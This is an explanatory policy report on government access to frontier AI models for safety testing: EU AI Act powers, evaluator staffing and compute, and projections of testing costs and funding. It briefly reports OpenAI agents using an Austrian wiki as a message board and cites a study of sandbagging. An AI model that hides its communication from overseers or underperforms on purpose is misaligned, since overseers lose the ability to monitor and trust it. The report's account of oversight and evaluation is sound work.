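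Auditors may also go easy on the companies that hire them. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require auditors to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the auditor had found the problem and recommended a suitable remedy. This would give auditors a strong reason to report problems. But very few companies would be large enough to need such an auditor, so losing one client could still ruin an auditing firm.

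Neither proposal is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By 17 September, the full House had not taken up any of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved that summer, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Like the NAIRR bills, H.R. 9925 will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Until Congress acts, the government's access to closed models before release will depend largely on what developers agree to and how much pressure the administration applies.

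## How do the European Union and other countries equip their evaluators?

A developer can refuse to let the British or US government test its model, but it risks a fine if it refuses the European Union. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever their developers are based. The Commission uses these powers through its AI Office.

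### What the Commission may demand

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers, each stronger than the last. The Commission can request documents and information from a developer under Article 91 of the AI Act, evaluate the model under Article 92, and order the developer to act under Article 93.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds. The office may check whether a developer is obeying the AI Act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from the most advanced models, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientists. In both cases it must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The Commission can then request access through an API or other technical means, including source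 code.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, allows the Commission to request a model's weights, access to the machines that host it, and the means to inspect and change the system while it runs. The Commission may even request every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must also remove any technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation, which could include safety filters.

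The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging of its tests, whereas AISI had to rely on developers' guarantees that they would not record its questions. Access to the hosting machines could also help the Commission check that logging is off.

The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the developer's service. Suppose it wanted to finish the 800-run hacking test, with its maximum of 40 billion tokens, within a week. The service would have to process

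40,000,000,000 / (7 × 86,400) ≈ 66,000 tokens per second.

A developer's usual customer limits could make such a test impossible, but the Commission can set the required speed in its decision. The developer would then have to provide the chips, although the regulation does not specify who pays for them.

### Does the power cover unreleased models?

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The AI Act is less clear on this, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers any model it has not yet released.

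The Commission could reply that the new regulation lets it order urgent measures to keep a model off the market, which would make little sense if its powers began only after release. It could order them only if there were both initial evidence that the developer had broken the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Until a court settles the question, the Commission's legal authority is clearest once a model is on sale in the EU.

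EU evaluators have even more difficulty getting access to a model that the developer does not offer in Europe. Anthropic initially gave Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations, and could therefore argue that the model was not on the EU market.

### Penalties

Under Article 93, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue first, in which the developer can make commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

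The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Developers can also be fined for refusing access to a model or for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information.

However, fines take time to impose. After the Commission sends a developer its preliminary findings, the developer has at least 21 days to respond, and AISI could finish most of its standard tests in less time. A developer determined to delay a test might decide that a fine months later is worth paying. The threat of losing access to the EU market is probably a stronger incentive to cooperate.

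### How the EU has used its powers

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models that may pose systemic risks. Cornelißen reports that requests went to more than 30 companies. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency.

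The requests may have missed the companies that matter most for frontier testing. Cornelißen reports that they went mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office, and that the Commission would not confirm whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. By contrast, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described them to Euractiv as demands on leading developers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

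All of these were requests for information. The Commission does not appear to have announced a compulsory evaluation under Article 92, though its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, recall them. He was answering a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. In one incident, which OpenAI had reported to the Commission, the agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and evaluators can learn from these reports which behaviour to test for.

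The EU gained access to two of the strongest hacking models without ordering the developers to provide it. The New Indian Express reports in *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after negotiations with Anthropic. ENISA already had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Abdullahi (2026) points out in *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI* that European officials no longer had to rely only on Anthropic's own assessment of Mythos 5.

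The EU's cyber watchdog got access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic had promised it, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026), and the newer Mythos 5.1 remained closed to the EU. AISI had tested Mythos 5 before its release in June. The US export restrictions that month may explain part of the delay, but they also suggest that European law cannot guarantee access when the US government objects.

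### Who does the testing

The AI Office has fewer specialists than its powers might suggest. In July 2026 it had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. AISI, which has no enforcement duties, has more than 100 technical staff.

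Reports differ on whether the EU's AI Office will get more staff soon. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, describes 38 additional staff as part of an expansion already under way. Soares reports that the Commission has only proposed the 38 posts and that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If Soares is right, the AI Office may have to rely on its existing staff for the first months of enforcement.

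Outside scientists provide some support to the European Union's AI Office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts that advises the office and national authorities. The Commission can also appoint panel members to carry out evaluations themselves. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the office's lead scientific adviser and helps with model testing.

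The AI Office has also hired contractors to build its tests. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* valued the contracts at €9.08 million. Five of the six contracts each cover one kind of risk. The contractors will hold workshops to work out how harm could happen, write tests that stay private to the Commission, and carry out red teaming or uplift studies at the office's request.

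| Contract | Value |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| Hacking | €2 million |
| Loss of control over AI | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Risks to society, and the technical system for running tests (two contracts) | €2.28 million in total |

The first four values come from *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, and the last is what remains of the total.

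The non-profit FAR.AI leads the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), it will work with five other organisations for three years. If they receive the full €1.8 million, the six organisations will have an average of €100,000 each per year. That might pay for one specialist at each organisation, but a large uplift study with human volunteers would quickly use up the money.

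The EU also has rules on its experts' independence. Before appointing someone to evaluate a model under Article 92, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with that or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to the choice. These rules guard against bias towards a company, but in a small field they may also rule out some of the most experienced people. FAR.AI, for example, worked with Anthropic researchers on the sandbagging study described earlier.

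A developer might also object that an expert is biased against it. SaferAI, one of FAR.AI's partners, was behind a July letter urging the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". The letter doesn't make SaferAI's tests unreliable, but publishing the methods where possible would make such objections easier to answer.

### Europe's supercomputers

The AI Office does not appear to have a supercomputer. The best public evidence of how it gets compute is *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission's official notice for the testing contracts. One contract covers software for testing agents and "Cloud infrastructure support", which suggests that the office will rent at least some of its machines.

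Even a small part of that contract could pay for a lot of testing. If the office spent €500,000 on renting chips at $3 per chip-hour, and a euro was worth about a dollar, it would get roughly 167,000 chip-hours. That is enough for nearly 90 hacking tests of a trillion-parameter open-weight model, at 1,900 chip-hours each.

The EU and its member states also share a network of supercomputers through a joint body called EuroHPC. The largest is JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, which opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 of Nvidia's H100-generation chips. Running all year, it would provide

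24,000 × 8,760 ≈ 210 million chip-hours,

more than four times as much as Britain's Isambard-AI. JUPITER would take about 20 months to repeat the training of Grok 4, but it could do the 800-run test in five minutes if the work spread evenly across the machine.

By October 2025, EuroHPC had also chosen 19 "AI factories", centres that give start-ups, companies and researchers access to AI supercomputers and technical help. The next step is much larger "gigafactories". In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five of these, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. If the chips were no faster than H100s, one gigafactory could repeat Grok 4's training in about five months.

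EuroHPC does not appear to reserve any of this capacity for the AI Office. Its main application routes serve science and industry, and the countries that help pay for the machines allocate part of the computing time themselves. Reserving 1% of one gigafactory would be enough, since it would provide 8.8 million chip-hours a year, or about 4,600 of the 800-run tests.

If the Commission used its powers to obtain the weights of a closed model, a supercomputer with many outside users would be a risky place to keep them. A leak could make developers and the US government resist future requests, so the Commission might do better to test closed models on the developers' machines.

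### Six countries compared

Few other governments have powers like the Commission's, and few of their testing bodies are known to get access to closed models before release. The table shows where countries outside the EU stood at the end of 2025.

| | Main testing body | Public compute | Access to unreleased models | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office; ENISA for cybersecurity | JUPITER, about 24,000 chips, plus other shared machines | Legal power, but unclear before release | Joint international tests |
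| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$2 billion investment programme | None confirmed | Joint international tests |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | ABCI 3.0, about 6,100 chips | Cooperation agreement with Anthropic, but no confirmed early access | Joint international tests; testing guides |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute at a state research centre | About 13,000 chips funded in 2025 | None confirmed | Joint international tests |
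| Singapore | AI Safety Institute at Nanyang Technological University | ASPIRE 2A+, 320 chips | None confirmed | Joint international tests; a regional red-teaming study |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of research bodies | About 38,000 chips at subsidised prices | None confirmed | No tests of frontier models known |
| China | Several state-linked bodies | Many state-backed centres, with no single published total | Compulsory security assessment before public launch | Risk study by Shanghai AI Laboratory |

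The amount of compute a country has in the table has little to do with what it can test. Singapore's machine is by far the smallest listed, but it could complete the 800-run test on a trillion-parameter open-weight model in about six hours. India has far more chips, but it mainly offers them to start-ups and researchers who want to build AI. Neither country has confirmed access to the newest closed models.

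Canada's institute is called CAISI, as the American centre was until October. The Canadian government gave it C$50 million over five years. The government's compute programme has 40 times as much money, but most of that is for companies and researchers.

Japan has concentrated on methods. Its institute published guides to evaluation and red teaming in 2024, and in October 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic to collaborate on ways of testing AI. The agreement could lead to earlier access to Anthropic's models, but it does not oblige the company to submit them.

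South Korea comes closest to the EU in relying on law. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce risks and report what they have done. But the maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (around $20,000), which would be less of a burden to a large developer than delaying a release by a day.

### State-linked testing in China

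Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering many generative AI services to the public. A national standard calls for companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer.

These checks mainly cover content, including political speech that the government forbids. A model could pass by refusing questions about forbidden content and still be good at hacking. The company also does much of the testing itself before the regulator examines the service.

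Other state-linked bodies study risks closer to those that Western institutes test for. In July 2025, the state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory published a study of how leading Chinese and foreign models performed on hacking, biology, persuasion, deception and self-replication. The laboratory concluded that none had crossed its "red lines", although many had reached a level that called for stronger precautions. It also develops its own models, so it is less independent than a body that only tests models.

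### What governments gain by working together

Ten governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China did not join. In December 2025 the network took a new name that emphasises measurement and evaluation, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator.

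The network's first joint exercise tested the general knowledge of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, its tendency to make up facts, and its performance in several languages. It showed that small differences in how institutes set up the same test could change the results. This is useful to know because a developer could otherwise cite one government's finding to dismiss another's.

Singapore led the second exercise, in which institutes tested two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. A single institute would have struggled to find native speakers for every language, or to notice when an automatic grader had misread an answer. A third exercise in 2025 tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

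Governments that share testing work save more labour than compute. If the seven governments in the table each ran the 800-run hacking test, they would spend at most about $336,000 in total. Running it only once would save up to about $288,000, a small amount for seven governments, and there would be no second result to reveal a mistake. Sharing test questions and software could save far more. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, another testing tool, are both free to use, so a new institute does not have to write its own control program.

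Governments can also share expertise by hiring the same people. SecureBio (2026) is developing biological tests for the AI Office and previously won a contract from the American testing centre. Its staff can apply what they learn about good test design in both places. But if both governments came to depend on the same few specialists, they could repeat the same errors.

The need for secrecy limits what governments can share with each other. Each extra government that holds the AI Office's private test questions makes a leak more likely. The AI Act also lets the Commission exchange companies' confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under agreements that protect it adequately, so a test result that contains trade secrets may never reach Japan or Canada.

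For the same reason, joint exercises work best with open-weight models. Britain and the United States tested closed models together in 2024, but each had its own agreements with the developers. Joining the network does not give Kenya or South Korea access under those agreements.

Most of the strongest closed models are American, so the US government can also limit what its partners test, as it reportedly did with AISI in September 2026. The EU has more bargaining power than most countries because of its large market, but using that power could start a trade dispute. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump warned that it would pay "a very big price".

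Countries outside the United States have more control over models from their own developers than over American ones. The EU can test models from France's Mistral, and Canada can approach Cohere, without Washington's consent. If several governments agreed to accept each other's results, a developer could submit a model for one thorough test instead of several short ones. That would give companies a reason to cooperate with a small institute that has little bargaining power.

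## Can public budgets keep up with the cost of testing?

Most governments could afford to test frontier models at today's prices. An 800-run hacking test costs about $8,000, so even a small testing body could examine every important release. But the hardest tests need more tokens every year. Public budgets will keep up only if token prices fall about as fast as token use grows, or governments find cheaper ways to test.

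### Falling prices and rising bills

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly a fixed level of AI performance has become cheaper. They collected the lowest token prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025 from archived web pages. They multiplied these by the number of tokens that each model had used on three benchmarks, which gave the cost of running each benchmark once. They then fitted the equation

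log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time,

where logit(score) is the logarithm of score / (1 − score). The term β₂ shows how fast the cost changed for models with the same score.

| Benchmark | Annual fall in cost for the same score | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
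| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

These figures leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. When every model is included, the falls were smaller, at 3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold. The software estimate is based on only a few models, and its range is so wide that the cost might have risen.

The researchers estimate that better algorithms cut costs about threefold a year, more than any other factor. Cheaper hardware cut them by roughly another 30% a year, and competition between companies probably explains much of the rest of the decline.

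Yet the cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose, because developers kept releasing larger models that reason for longer. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price falls tenfold but a small improvement in score takes 100 times as much computation, so the best result costs ten times as much. In their data, the cost of running the model with the record score rose between threefold and 18-fold a year.

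Government testers face that rising cost because their job is to test the newest models. If they didn't spend more on each test, they would miss some of the progress. On GPQA-Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of the test constant. The difference was much smaller on the mathematics and software benchmarks.

Falling prices also affect what governments should look for. Suppose an attack takes a billion tokens and costs $1,200 to attempt today. If the price of that level of ability falls five- to tenfold in a year, the same attack will cost $120 to $240. A tester who spends only what criminals can afford now could miss an ability that criminals will soon be able to afford.

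### Agent tests in 2026

Testing agents costs much more than testing models on lists of questions. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of running three models once through five agent benchmarks, using figures from a public leaderboard in June 2026. The table shows the cheapest and the most expensive model on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Lowest cost | Highest cost |
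|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | $641 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | $2,270 (Claude 5) |
| GAIA | 165 | $122 (GPT-5.5) | $1,305 (Claude 5) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $715 (Claude 5) | $935 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| SWT-bench | 500 | $460 (GPT-5.5) | $810 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Commit0 | 54 | $64 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | $674 (Claude 5) |

Ten attempts at every SWE-bench Verified task would cost between $7,150 and $9,350, close to the $8,000 for the hacking test. A government can't budget accurately without knowing which models it will test, because costs vary greatly between them. On GAIA, which tests general assistants, Claude 5 cost more than ten times as much as GPT-5.5.

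In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) found an even wider spread of costs in an older set of results, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Its 242 runs, each taking one agent through one benchmark, cost about $46,000, or $190 on average. The most expensive run cost $2,829. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost of a single task ranged from 8 cents to $32, depending on the model and its scaffold.

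Model providers also charge only about a tenth of the normal price for stored text that an agent rereads. A developer could greatly raise or lower the cost of a government's tests by changing this discount, without changing its headline prices.

### What the evaluators have to spend

CAISSI, the US testing centre, receives $10 million a year. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News puts this at about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. That roughly agrees with AISI's *About* page, which gives £66 million per financial year, or about $89 million at October 2026 exchange rates. But the page still places AISI in a department that the UK government abolished in July, so the figure may be out of date.

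Britain has since promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spent evenly over three years, this would raise AISI's funding to £106 million a year. The money is part of a package of AI measures that HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced on 24 October, four days before the Budget. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) puts the total for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million.

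Neither body can spend its whole budget on running tests. AISI also pays for research and has more than £15 million to award in grants. Staff are another large expense, even though AISI, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, pays less than private companies. If CAISSI had 30 employees who each cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, it would have only $2.5 million left for everything else.

### A programme of 180 tests

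Suppose a government tests 12 models a year in five domains, such as hacking, biology, chemistry, software engineering and loss of control. It tests each model in three set-ups: with its safeguards on, with them off, and after fine-tuning. If every test costs $8,000, the programme costs

12 × 5 × 3 × $8,000 = $1.44 million a year.

CAISI could pay for the testing programme with 14% of its budget, and AISI with less than 2%. But the total depends heavily on the cost of each run. If every run cost as much as the most expensive one in AISI's hacking study, the programme would cost up to $8.64 million.

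To estimate how the cost might grow, it helps to combine two trends. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a year, that multiplies them by

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

AISI's power law relates the length of a task to the tokens it needs, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. When the longest tasks that models can solve become ten times as long, the tokens for those tasks therefore grow by a factor of between

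10^0.7 ≈ 5 and 10^1.0 = 10.

Token prices would have to fall five- to tenfold a year to keep the cost of these tests level. The table shows what happens to the programme if prices fall by less, assuming that every test grows at the same rate.

| Yearly growth in tokens | Yearly change in token prices | Cost now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | None | $1.44 million | $7.2 million | $36 million |
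| Fivefold | 30% fall | $1.44 million | $5.0 million | $17.6 million |
| Fivefold | Fivefold fall | $1.44 million | $1.44 million | $1.44 million |
| Tenfold | Fivefold fall | $1.44 million | $2.9 million | $5.8 million |
| Tenfold | None | $1.44 million | $14.4 million | $144 million |

With fivefold annual growth and no fall in prices, the programme would take 72% of CAISI's present budget after one year and more than three times the whole budget after two. It would take about 40% of AISI's £66 million after two years, but after three it would cost $180 million, twice what AISI receives. Britain's larger budget could therefore cover the programme for one or two years longer than the US budget, but no ordinary public budget can grow fivefold every year.

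### Why the projection could be wrong

The five- to tenfold fall in prices found by Gundlach and colleagues may not cancel out the growth in tokens. They measured the cost of reaching a fixed score, which falls partly because newer models reach the same score more efficiently. A government has to test the newest model at whatever its developer charges, and that model's token price may fall slowly or not at all, even while last year's abilities become much cheaper.

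The projection could also be too high, because the power law comes only from hacking and software tasks, and the medical benchmark that AISI tried needed almost no extra compute. If only two of the five domains grew fivefold a year and the other three stayed the same, the programme would cost $3.7 million after one year and $15.3 million after two.

The government could also lengthen only some of the tasks in each test. Suppose one task in ten becomes 25 times as expensive over two years and the rest stay as they are. The cost of the test then rises by a factor of

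0.9 + (0.1 × 25) = 3.4,

and the whole programme costs $4.9 million instead of $36 million. In an 80-task test, though, only eight tasks would show how well the model copes with the longest work, so that part of the result would be much less certain.

Time horizons are imprecise as well. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gives a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, a difference of more than a year's progress at the present rate. A trend across many models is more reliable than any one estimate, but small errors in the trend add up. If the horizon doubled every five months instead of every 3.6, it would grow only about 5.3-fold a year, and tokens would grow three- to fivefold.

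AISI expects that the relationship between task length and tokens could also change as models learn to use fewer tokens, or differ in subjects where an agent can take shortcuts. Costs could exceed the power-law estimate because testers also have to pay for failed runs.

The projection also leaves out the cost of the people who prepare the tests. Measuring how long a task takes a person requires someone to do it. If three specialists each tried 20 week-long tasks, the work would take 2,400 hours in total and cost $240,000 at $100 an hour. Lower token prices would not reduce that cost. Longer tasks may not delay the results as much as they raise the cost, however, because AI systems are usually much faster than humans at the tasks they solve, according to METR.

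### Stopping tests early

Testers can save money by ending a run once its outcome is fairly clear. In an example from Shi and colleagues, an agent fixed a software bug at step 23 and then took another 22 steps to check its work. Stopping after the fix would have produced the same score for about half the cost.

The EarlyEval method trains two small statistical models on records of earlier agents attempting the same benchmark. One estimates the chance that the current run will succeed, and the other estimates the chance that it will fail. Both estimates draw on signs such as an agent repeating the same edit while the error message stays the same. When either estimate passes a preset threshold, the software stops the run and records the predicted result.

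On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of runs early, and 95% of its predictions were correct. It cut input tokens by 33% and output tokens by 29%. Agents' scores changed by only 1.1 percentage points on average.

This method is riskier for tests of dangerous abilities. At the same rates, it would stop 280 runs of an 800-run test and give about 14 of them the wrong score. Those errors hardly matter if a model succeeds half the time, but if it succeeds only 5% of the time, there are only 40 successes, and missing a few could change the conclusion. Newer models are also better at recovering from mistakes, so a predictor trained on older models might stop a run that would have succeeded.

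Testers can also cut costs by repeating each task fewer times. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues argue in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* that fixed-size benchmarks either waste compute or give unreliable results, because different decisions need different levels of precision. They propose checking results as they arrive and stopping when there is enough evidence for the decision at hand.

AISI has built a free tool, optstop, that works in a similar way. It tracks the range in which a model's true score probably lies, and ends the test once that range is narrow enough or no longer changing. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, it requires more data, because AISI warns that early stopping is most dangerous when successes are rare. Cautious users can run a test in full while the tool records when it would have stopped.

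*Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, reports savings of 57% to 97% in an evaluation with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each. That would leave between 60 and 860 of the 2,000 planned runs. Sixty runs can't cover every task even once, so the largest savings suit testers who want an average score, not those looking for a single dangerous success. AISI tried the tool on mathematics, science questions and writing, where attempts are short and cheap, but a hacking test with only ten long attempts per task has less to cut.

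Even large savings give governments only limited extra time. If costs grow fivefold a year, that growth cancels out a one-third saving in about three months, a 57% saving in about six months, and a 97% saving in just over two years.

Early stopping doesn't make a tester more dependent on the developer, since the tester controls the software, but it does give the developer more to dispute. A company could object that the government stopped a test when the results looked bad, or scored a run that never finished. The government would find it easier to answer such complaints if it fixed the rules in advance and recorded every decision to stop, as optstop does.

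### Predicting results from cheaper runs

A government could also run tests with small token budgets and estimate what the model would do with larger ones. AISI says it is developing methods for this. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets that show whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks.

In AISI's earlier example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If success rises by the same amount with each doubling of tokens, the model should succeed about 16% of the time with 8 million. A tester could stop every run at 8 million tokens, measure the success rate at 2 million and 8 million, and use the rise per doubling to predict the rate at 50 million. This would use at least 84% fewer tokens than letting every run continue to 50 million.

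Even if the line were straight, the prediction would be less precise than a direct measurement, with a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points instead of 1.6 for 800 independent runs. A bigger danger is that the line may bend. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 8 million would have recorded no successes and predicted none at any token budget.

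Testers can also predict a result from fewer tasks. Ndzomga proposes keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, because very easy and very hard tasks are little help in ranking agents. Doing so removed 44% to 70% of the tasks but still ranked agents in nearly the right order. Predictions of their scores were much less reliable, especially for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds.

A ranking can help a buyer choose between products, but a government deciding whether a model is dangerous needs to know what the model can do. The filter also removes the hardest tasks, where a new ability would first appear. It would be more useful for deciding which models deserve a full test than for replacing a full test.

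A prediction is weaker evidence than a demonstration, so it gives testers less authority over a reluctant developer. A company may accept that its model broke into a network when officials can show the record, but it can more easily dismiss a forecast that the model would have done so with six times as many tokens. Testers who rely on predictions therefore need enough money, and enough time with the model, to run the full test when a forecast is alarming.

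### Free access from developers

Developers could give governments free tokens for testing their models. This would remove most of the cost of testing closed models, and it would cost developers less than what they charge customers for the same tokens. But a developer could also limit how many tokens it provides, and too few would make its model look less capable than it is.

Britain is already accepting large-scale company resources for related work. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new public biosecurity laboratory. The government is investing £100 million in it, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The full £200 million would be about three times AISI's yearly budget and, if nobody else contributes, two-thirds of the laboratory's resources.

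That does not mean the laboratory will hide bad news about the two companies. Its main purpose is to defend against biological threats, not to judge AI models. But if its scientists found that one of the companies' models made those threats worse, they would have to report on a donor whose support might be hard to replace.

A company can have a lot of control over what even a willing outside assessor publishes. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

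METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know they are seeing only part of the evidence, though they cannot check the rest. A government that accepts free tokens should want at least the same right. It could also agree with the company on a multi-year token allowance before any results are known, and keep enough money to buy tokens itself if the company withdraws its support.

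### Reserved public chips

A government that owns chips can protect its testers from rising token prices by reserving some computing time for them. For trillion-parameter open-weight models, the 180 tests would need at most

180 × 1,900 = 342,000 chip-hours.

That is 0.7% of what Britain's Isambard-AI can provide in a year. The programme would need 3.6% of the machine after one fivefold rise, 18% after two and 90% after three. The third rise would leave little for scientists unless Britain had built more capacity by then.

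Reserved capacity makes testers more independent than any other funding arrangement does, but only when they test models whose weights the government holds. For closed models, it would be used to run the sandboxes and little else. A sensible reserve would therefore be small but guaranteed to be available at short notice.

### Charging developers for tests

Governments could instead make developers pay, just as the US Food and Drug Administration charges companies that apply to sell new drugs. If the cost of the 180-test programme rose to $36 million a year, it would be $3 million for each of the 12 models. The total would be about 0.07% of the $50 billion that OpenAI alone planned to spend on compute in 2026. Even a $180 million programme would cost less than 0.4% of that sum.

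How a government collects the money for testing would affect its testers' independence. If companies paid for each test, the testing body would lose income whenever a company refused to take part, and might become reluctant to offend the companies that paid it most. A yearly levy on all large developers would avoid this, because the amount a company owed would not depend on its test results. This would work best if the treasury collected the levy and gave the testers a fixed budget.

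A levy should also depend on a developer's revenue or spending on compute. A flat charge of $3 million per model would hardly affect OpenAI but could discourage a university or a small company from releasing a model. A levy based on compute would also raise more money as companies trained larger models. That income might still grow more slowly than the cost of testing, so legislators would need a way to adjust the rate.

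A levy would require a law, since companies could otherwise refuse to pay it, just as they can refuse a test. Some companies might welcome better-funded testers. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Funding the centre from general taxation would be simpler than creating a levy and would keep it equally free of OpenAI's control, but Congress would have to increase its budget each time the tests became more expensive.
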